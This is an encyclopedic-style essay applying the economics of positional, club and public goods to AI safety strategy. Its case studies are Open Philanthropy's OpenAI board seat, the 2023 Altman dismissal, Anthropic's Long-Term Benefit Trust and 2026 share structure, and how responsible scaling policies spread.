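# Positional and public-good strategies in AI safety organizations

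## AI safety organizations and the two kinds of goods they pursue

AI safety organizations try to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. They include companies, nonprofits, funders and government institutes, and together with their staff and donors they form the safety community. Some of their effort goes into what economists call positional goods, which only a few can hold, such as seats on the boards of AI companies, jobs inside those companies, access to governments and first pick of the best recruits. They also work on public goods, which everyone can use at once, such as published research, shared tests and standards. Several long disputes over strategy in AI safety involve the difference between these two kinds of goods.

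### The safety community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it changed its purpose in 2005, after staff came to think that AGI could do humanity great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the mid-2000s, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought ideas from both institutes to a much wider readership. People at both institutes thought that aligning AGI with human values would be extremely hard, and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point. Critics objected that only a minority of them had a background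 in technical AI research.

Personal contacts mattered from early on. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

Large donors arrived in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, and joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI for everyone's benefit. A year later the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began a grant program on AI risk under Holden Karnofsky, and by 2023 it had granted $330 million in the field. The money paid for courses, conferences, fellowships and academic research, and it kept MIRI and the Oxford institute going. Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, expected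 AI to improve gradually and thought its safety problems more tractable than MIRI did, so they favored studying real systems and working close to the companies that built them. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. After 2020 Amodei left to start a competitor, Anthropic, and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that later incubated the model-testing organization METR.

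Today's AI safety organizations fall roughly into four groups. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and employ safety teams. Nonprofits do research, test models, campaign, or train newcomers, as the mentoring program MATS does. Funders pay for most of the nonprofits. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and help write standards. Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether the companies belong on this list. Campos and Schiff report that some members regard OpenAI and Anthropic as far more concerned about risk than a company like Meta, while others hold them chiefly responsible for speeding up the technology that the community fears.

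Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied what holds these groups together. In a talk summary published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they trace the field's ideas to effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with limited resources), longtermism (concern for the far future) and the study of existential risk. They argue that the overlapping circles around these ideas have merged into one "epistemic community", which sustains itself by building its membership and producing knowledge, each reinforcing the other. They studied four sites: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Much of the work from these sites is free for anyone to read. But Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to keep its voice in the debate about AI because its members hold positions across the technology industry, universities and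 policy organizations.

### Theories of change

A theory of change is an organization's account of how its activities will lead to the outcome it wants. A positional strategy is a theory of change that works by gaining a scarce position of influence. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the most discussed example in the field. One argument for the grant was that it would give the foundation more say in how OpenAI worked, which would lead to more attention to safety there. Critics answered that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI in general. Defenders replied that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised the same sum slightly earlier or from somebody else. If they are right, the money itself changed little, and the case for the grant rests almost entirely on the influence that came with it.

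*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and other researchers, reflected a different theory of change. It described safety problems in terms familiar to working machine-learning researchers, so that anyone with the skills could take them up. Campos and Schiff count it among the works that brought AI safety into mainstream academic research. It could have this effect regardless of which laboratory read it first or how many others had already read it.

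### Rival goods, public goods and clubs

A good is rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others, and nonrival when everyone can use it at once. The economist Paul Samuelson built the modern theory of public goods on this property in 1954. He defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). A year later he expressed the distinction in algebra, which KEI's *Social Goods* reproduces. If two people share a total quantity *X* of a private good such as bread, their portions add up to the total: *X*₁ + *X*₂ = *X*. With a public good such as national defense, each person has the whole quantity: *X*₁ = *X* and *X*₂ = *X*.

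Richard Musgrave introduced the second property, excludability, in 1959. A good is excludable when its owner can keep others from using it. Textbooks now define a public good as one that is both nonrival and nonexcludable. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, credits this definition to Musgrave more than to Samuelson. A published safety method fits this definition well. Once the description is online, a thousand laboratories can use the method without leaving less of it for others, and the people who wrote it cannot stop them.

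Few goods fit the definition of a public good perfectly. The economist Stephen Enke complained in 1955 that most of what governments provide, from highways to hospitals, gets worse as more people use it, and Samuelson conceded that the pure public good was a "polar case", useful mainly as a benchmark for real ones. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) observes that a library is also of little use to people who live hundreds of miles away. Safety research has similar limits. A method for reading the internal workings of a large model is in principle open to all, but only those with access to such a model can apply it. A company that discovers a safety method can also choose whether to make it a public good by publishing it or to keep it secret.

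A club good falls between private and public goods because it is nonrival among members but closed to outsiders. James Buchanan introduced the idea in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), starting from the observation that wealthy households have their own swimming pools while other communities organize shared ones. The Fraser Institute explains that a swimming club has to decide the size of its pool and the number of its members together, because each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but also crowds the water. Reports of dangerous incidents that AI companies share only among themselves are a club good, since one company can read a report without reducing its value to another. A larger club would collect more reports, but each additional member also makes a leak more likely, and members who fear leaks will write less frankly. On Buchanan's reasoning, such a club has a best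 size, which may well be smaller than the whole industry.

### Why each party alone provides too little

How much of a public good should there be? Samuelson's condition is that provision should continue until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is what one more unit of the good is worth to the first party, and MC is what that unit costs to produce. We add the benefits because all the parties enjoy the same unit. Only one party can have the extra unit of a private good, so efficiency requires each buyer's marginal benefit to equal the cost. Jean Hindriks and Gareth Myles derive the condition in their textbook chapter *Public Goods* by measuring each benefit as the amount of a private good that a person would give up for one more unit of the public good.

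Suppose three AI companies can each pay for tests that reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each will publish the tests it builds. Each test costs $100,000. The first test catches the most obvious dangers, and each later one adds less.

| Test | Worth to each company | Worth to all three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120,000 | $360,000 | $100,000 |
| Second | $90,000 | $270,000 | $100,000 |
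| Third | $60,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Fourth | $40,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Fifth | $30,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The three companies together should have four tests, because each test costs $100,000 and the fourth is worth $120,000 to them jointly, while the fifth is worth only $90,000. (They can't build part of a test, so the joint benefit never exactly equals the cost.) A company acting alone compares the cost with its own benefit, shown in the second column. It will build the first test and stop, because the second would bring it only $90,000. The other two companies can use that test for free and face the same comparison for a second, so they build none. The three missing tests would have cost $300,000 and brought the companies $570,000 in benefits.

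Even the first test may not get built, because each company would rather wait for another to build it. Economists call this free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stark example, in which a good costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. A self-interested person therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the good is never produced.

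Charging each party according to what it says the good is worth does not solve the problem. In his 1954 paper, quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), Samuelson observed that each person gains by giving "false signals" and pretending to care less about the good than he does. A company that expects to pay in proportion to its answer has an incentive to call a shared safety test nearly worthless.

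A donor who wants to reduce the risk for everybody would use the third column instead, and would pay for all four tests without help. This is the economic case for having nonprofits and foundations supply public goods that companies neglect. Some free riding can remain, because a foundation with a limited budget may spend its money elsewhere in the hope that another foundation will pay.

### Positional goods

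Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but did not give it a compact definition. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one from Hirsch's examples, which include Old Master paintings, undiscovered tourist destinations and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. For example, a company can enlarge its board from five seats to nine, but each seat then carries a ninth of the vote instead of a fifth.

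The supply of a positional good cannot grow to meet demand. According to Hirsch, when more people want such a good, it becomes crowded, its price rises as in an auction, or the requirements for getting it increase, as when a leadership job comes to demand years of education that earlier holders never needed. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs that go to those with the most education. However much schooling the ten acquire, seven of them will not get one of those jobs. Similarly, a course that prepares people for influential posts in AI policy may change who gets the posts, and may make the holders better at them, but it does not create more posts.

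Robert Frank, the economist who has since done the most with the term, emphasizes comparison with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But when offered four weeks of vacation where others have six, or two weeks where others have one, most choose the four weeks. Frank therefore treats housing as a positional good, but not vacation time. He compares the resulting spending to an arms race, in which two countries buy weapons to keep up with each other and end up no safer, with less left for everything else.

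The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift offered a third definition in 2006, in which a positional good's worth to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. Their examples include legal representation and political influence, so of the three definitions, theirs best fits organizations that want to affect decisions. Hirsch's idea of fixed supply still best explains why people have to compete for so many of these goods.

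A rival good is positional only if its value depends on how much of it others have. A nonprofit's salary budget is rival, since the money that pays one researcher cannot pay another, but it buys roughly as much research whether or not another nonprofit has an equal budget. A casting vote, which breaks ties, is entirely positional because if every member of a committee had one, none of them could use it to break a tie. A salary budget becomes positional when two organizations bid for the same dozen specialists, because the size of each budget then matters mainly in comparison with the other. The result is called talent capture, in which one organization or camp draws in scarce skilled people and leaves others with fewer.

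Seeking position does not imply a selfish motive. Frank holds that positional races come less from envy than from the dependence of many important rewards on relative standing. Tyssedal draws a stronger conclusion from Hirsch, that such competition can arise even among people who care nothing for status. Two candidates may each want a board seat only to prevent a catastrophe, but one of them will still lose. Selfish motives can also produce public goods. Safety research that a company publishes to impress recruits or regulators is just as useful to its readers.

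The table lists the positional good alongside the four combinations of rivalry and excludability. It is only partly a separate category, because a seat or a vote is also rival and excludable, but the last question in the table distinguishes it from the others.

| Kind of good | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Does its worth depend on others lacking it? | Example in AI safety |
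|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Not as a rule | A nonprofit's salary budget |
| Common resource | Yes | No | No | Public attention to warnings about AI |
| Club good | Not among members | Yes | Not among members | Incident reports that companies share only with each other |
| Public good | No | No | No | A published safety method |
| Positional good | Yes | Usually | Yes | A casting vote on a company's board |

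### A test for classifying an activity

Most goods can be classified as positional or public by asking whether they would be worth less to the organization if others had them too. "Others" must include parties with different aims, because an organization may welcome an ally having the same good. Having the same good means sharing in it, not duplicating the work that produced it. A second team that repeats a finished study has wasted its time, but that does not make the study positional.

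A safety group loses nothing when every AI company adopts a method it has published, and if its aim is to make AI safer, the adoption serves that aim. Credit for being first, however, is a positional good. It helps the group win grants and recruits, and it would be worth little if everyone had it. Even the most open research therefore has a small positional good attached.

A board seat is a positional good because its value depends on how many seats others hold. If a five-member board is split two to two on whether to delay a risky product, the fifth director, from a safety organization, decides the question. If investors who oppose the delay then gain two additional seats, the same director loses four to three.

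Whether a legislative fellowship is closer to a public good or a positional good depends on what the funder is paying for. Suppose a nonprofit pays an AI specialist to work for a year in a legislator's office. If an industry association places a second fellow nearby, the specialist's explanation of how a model works is as good as before, but the second fellow will take some of the legislator's limited time. A funder that would be equally happy with any competent person in the post is supplying expertise, which is close to a public good, while one that needs the fellow to share its views is pursuing a positional good.

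Many organizations and individuals do both kinds of work. Amodei and Christiano attended the dinner at which OpenAI took shape, later led its safety team, and in the same period helped write a paper that anyone could use. The two kinds of work can also be steps in a single plan. Campos and Schiff connect both researchers' influence to their access to the best models and to industry resources, which outsiders lacked. Amodei and Christiano used that access partly to do research for publication.

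An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's systems and information as an employee, has a similar plan. This access is a positional good because a company will let few outsiders so close to its secrets, and a regulator or a competing evaluator might have wanted the same place. But if the evaluator can publish its findings, they are a public good, available to competing companies, governments and critics. If the company can veto publication, the public gets only what the company chooses to release.

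## Board seats and formal control of AI companies

A company's board appoints and can dismiss its chief executive, so a board seat should give an outsider more direct influence than almost any other position. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best-documented attempt by a safety-minded funder to get a board seat.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research. OpenAI had first approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation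 responded with this proposal.

The foundation thought the money might do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for giving it "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the two industrial groups, OpenAI and DeepMind, that it believed were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. The foundation thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well ten or more years ahead, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it react to many possible futures, while a particular line of research might suit only one.

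The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter for the foundation's reasoning as well as for propriety, because it had ranked OpenAI among the two leading groups largely on its technical advisors' views, and some of those views may have come from OpenAI's own staff.

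For its later reviews, the foundation set itself three questions:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, or to the foundation's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agree about the main risks?

Renewal after three years would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks from AI, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it do so.

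### The dispute over the price

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Ben Hoffman, a writer in the same circles, disagreed with observers who thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. In the comments below the essay, he wrote that either the money allowed OpenAI to grow substantially, which he thought would increase the risk from AI, or it did not, and the foundation was trading its reputation for the seat.

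One commenter replied that OpenAI had famous founders, full funding and all the recruits it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Hoffman answered that he was worried about people deciding a year later where to put their efforts. He expected them to see the foundation funding OpenAI alongside the older safety groups and take this for a consensus.

Another commenter pointed out that the $1 billion had been pledged, not received. In 2024 OpenAI stated that, as a nonprofit, it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. On those figures the foundation supplied about a fifth of the donations rather than 3 percent, which makes the first half of Hoffman's dilemma look stronger than it did in 2017.

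A supporter of the grant later defended it after reviewing messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky. In this account, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not a concession to close a deal. The supporter also thought that the grant had probably only delayed OpenAI's next round of funding, which came in 2019. Karnofsky had used the seat to make room for safety and governance concerns and to press the other leaders to spend time on them. The supporter conceded that any one director's effect is hard to establish.

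A critic answered with an analogy. Suppose that research is like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, and that one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough that attracts large investors. The grant pays for 30 draws and other donors pay for *N*. The grant makes the difference only if all *N* of the other draws fail and at least one of the 30 succeeds, which has the probability

0.99ᴺ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

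If the other donors had given a full $1 billion, *N* would be 1,000 and the probability almost zero. They gave roughly $105 million, which makes the probability about 9 percent. The one-in-a-hundred chance is invented, so the 9 percent is not a real estimate, but the comparison shows how much the argument depends on the amount OpenAI received from other donors. The supporter rejected the analogy because investors also fund laboratories on the strength of a good story and smaller milestones. On that view, an OpenAI with less money would have raised its next round at a lower valuation and continued operating.

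### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei (by then his wife) and other former OpenAI staff launched Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was a director at a Georgetown University center on technology and security. The three-year grant had ended, and she served as an individual rather than as the foundation's representative.

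The board had meanwhile become more powerful. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's directors controlled it. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a vote on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three.

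Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former board members also testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. If these accounts are accurate, the directors could dismiss the chief executive but often lacked the information to take milder steps, such as questioning a product before its release.

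Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's about 770 employees, including board member Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors still had the legal powers they had used on November 17, but if they had refused to reinstate Altman, the nonprofit might soon have controlled a company with no staff. Under the deal that brought him back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

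*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, compares these events with an earlier dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which was what they had tried to prevent. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission." Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors and many of the researchers who cared most about safety have left.

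That judgment assumes the directors would have kept their influence by doing nothing. Toner has said that Altman was already trying to push her off the board that autumn, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavorably with Anthropic's. If so, she might have lost her seat even if the directors had waited, though more quietly and without anyone else being forced out.

### What the nonprofit kept after 2025

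In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares but has much more formal power than that stake would normally give it. According to Gioino, the foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. The state attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring also required the foundation to focus on safety and security.

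The weak point of these powers is that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the people meant to check the company are mostly those who oversee its business. Fried says that Altman selected the current board. He also thinks the Foundation's directors are legally no more constrained than those of 2023, so a later group could repeat that year's fight, although he doubts the present one will. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

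### The foundation's questions, answered

Open Philanthropy's second question is the easiest to answer. The foundation was right in 2017 to expect that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, and OpenAI is still one of the few leading AI companies. This was the riskiest part of the foundation's forecast, and many people at the time would have thought it unlikely.

The record suggests that the foundation's agreement with OpenAI's leaders declined. In 2017 the foundation knew of no clear remaining disagreements with them. Within four years several of the people it trusted most at OpenAI had left, including both of its technical advisors there. In 2023 Toner, a former member of the foundation's staff, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, though the vote was her own and the foundation did not necessarily share her view of him.

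It is much harder to say whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI. Karnofsky is said to have kept safety on the agenda during his years on the board, but no public evidence lets an outsider test that claim. The clearest effect of having someone like Toner on the board came in November 2023, when her vote helped remove Sam Altman as CEO, a decision that employees forced the board to reverse in under a week. The partnership may also have had less visible results, such as helping the careers of safety researchers whom OpenAI hired in those years, though some of that hiring would have happened anyway because OpenAI already had a safety team under Amodei.

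### Early investors in DeepMind

Several years earlier, worried investors had instead bought stakes in DeepMind. Its early backers included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the largest donors to work on AI risk. Tallinn and Musk both invested partly to keep an eye on the company.

A minority shareholder in a young company can ask questions, offer advice and make introductions, but cannot give orders. Google's purchase of DeepMind showed these limits. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Musk and Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's investment firm, tried to raise the money to buy the company themselves because Musk did not want Google to control the technology. They failed, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which gave the investors a profit but ended their standing in the company.

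DeepMind's founders kept more influence than their backers because Google needed the founders to stay. They got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. They also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Investors with ordinary shares lose their influence when they sell, and those who want a return will usually sell.

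### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to write safety-minded control into the company's charter in a form that nobody could buy out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form lets directors consider the public but makes them answer only to shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the remedy, describes a special class of shares, Class T, that gives a group of trustees the power to elect a number of directors that grows over time. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Class T shares pay them nothing.

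Outsiders soon questioned how much power the Trust had. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed the AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the trust agreement and that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Fried likes this feature. In his conversation with Gioino, before the share listing, he said that a large majority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, and that trustees who know this will not go too far. The two disagree mainly about the Trust's purpose. Stein-Perlman wants trustees who can resist investors when a lot of money is at stake, while Fried thinks that trustees with that much power would eventually wreck the company or their own cause.

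The Trust did not always use its power to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October 2026 the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. Of the six sitting directors, the Trust had chosen three and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. So for several months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him, because the trustees had not filled the vacancy.

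Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the listing's five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
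| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on general matters even if they all vote together, so the founders control the three board seats filled by the general vote. Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust elects the other four directors, although one of them needs an additional approval. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' extra votes lapse once fewer than three of the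 seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

The Trust's power is therefore real but indirect. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Their publicly known actions are mostly appointments, such as that of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to change course on safety.

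The trustees choose their own successors, so the Trust's character depends on a handful of people. Christiano was among the first five but left in 2024 for a government post. Lichtenberg lists the four who held seats at the time of the filing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. Its members may be harder to intimidate because they made their names elsewhere, but none of the four built a career on the technical problems they might have to judge.

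The trustees must also give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of new appointments, according to Zinner. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors there, but she can serve because the rules exempt companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

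Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving Anthropic's founders the legal right to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Roughly the same coalition, a chief executive and his staff, defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 without any such right.

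## Founding an AI company in order to influence the others

Directors and trustees can influence only the company they oversee. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, wanted to influence the whole industry and thought the best way to do so was to run a leading AI company themselves.

### The argument in four premises

The company published its reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The case has four premises:

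1. Powerful AI will probably arrive soon, whoever builds it. Anthropic's 2023 essay observed that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that more computing power made models predictably better. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called the coming transition "inevitable".
2. Some safety research needs frontier models. Certain dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and certain safety methods work only on large models.
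3. A leading company can set practices that its rivals copy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".
4. A leading company can inform the public and governments about the risks, and gain a hearing when it asks for rules.

Amodei concludes that Anthropic's existence can lower the overall risk from AI by changing what other companies do. His argument does not depend on Anthropic building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

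### A competitive lead with a public purpose

Amodei's main example of the race to the top is hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

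This is a positional strategy because recruits and customers go to the company that offers more than the others. Amodei says a company further back can also use it, but less effectively. The strategy is also meant to produce a public good, in the form of published safety methods and policies. On this theory, Anthropic succeeds when competitors adopt one of its practices, but that practice then stops attracting recruits to Anthropic. The company needs another practice, or better models, to stay attractive.

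Anthropic's publishing rules follow the same division. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it released safety research for others to use but generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. Withholding that research also protects its commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell from the rule alone which motive matters more.

### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

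The forecast in the first premise has held up well. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that AI progress might stall, but progress has accelerated. The argument also requires that AI would have advanced about as fast without Anthropic. Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Holden Karnofsky, who once held OpenAI's board seat for Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025, answered these critics in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that July. He disagrees with their usual picture of a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but races because the others do. He thinks too many of the companies do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and left them with one fewer rival and more recruits to choose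 from. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off on balance. He also told Wiblin that he is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

Two later developments weaken this reply. In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei proposing one. If they meant it, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought. Amodei also wrote that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, any months by which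 Anthropic has hastened powerful AI count heavily against the company, even if powerful AI was certain to arrive eventually.

### Whether safety research needs a frontier company

Amodei's strongest support for the second premise is a comparison between current models and those of 2023. The 2023 models could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for this research.

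That shows why researchers need access to strong models, but they may not need to own the company that makes them. Amodei himself proposes that companies embed evaluators from organizations such as METR. But a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, and outsiders who study a model may not be able to change how the company trains or sells it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes work that an outsider could hardly have done. To stop users from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, researchers built classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap, handle complaints about blocked requests that were harmless, and convince partners who sold the models that they should run the same checks. Karnofsky is unsure whether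 this goal deserved so much effort, but is confident that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without its safety policy.

### How company safety policies spread

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is also the best test of whether rivals copy the company. In such a policy, a company names capabilities that would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and states which protections it needs before going further. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the only signatories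 that already had detailed policies.

The sequence fits a race to the top, but Anthropic did not invent the idea. METR introduced it in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements*, and Karnofsky, who was not yet at Anthropic, helped develop and pitch it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore have been responding to METR's proposal as well as to Anthropic's example. The remaining companies had a separate reason to act because they had made a public promise to governments in the Seoul commitments.

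By a later edition of METR's survey, twelve companies had published safety policies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six organizations that accepted the Seoul commitments without publishing a policy, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Anthropic probably led other companies to publish policies sooner by showing that a commercial company could operate under one. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have gone without a policy if Anthropic had not published its own.

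### What the revisions kept and weakened

Companies can copy a policy without accepting much restraint, so the content of the policies matters more than their number. Anthropic keeps a public log of the revisions to its own policy, and these have both tightened and loosened the rules.

| Version | Date | Notable change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six | Looser |
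| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
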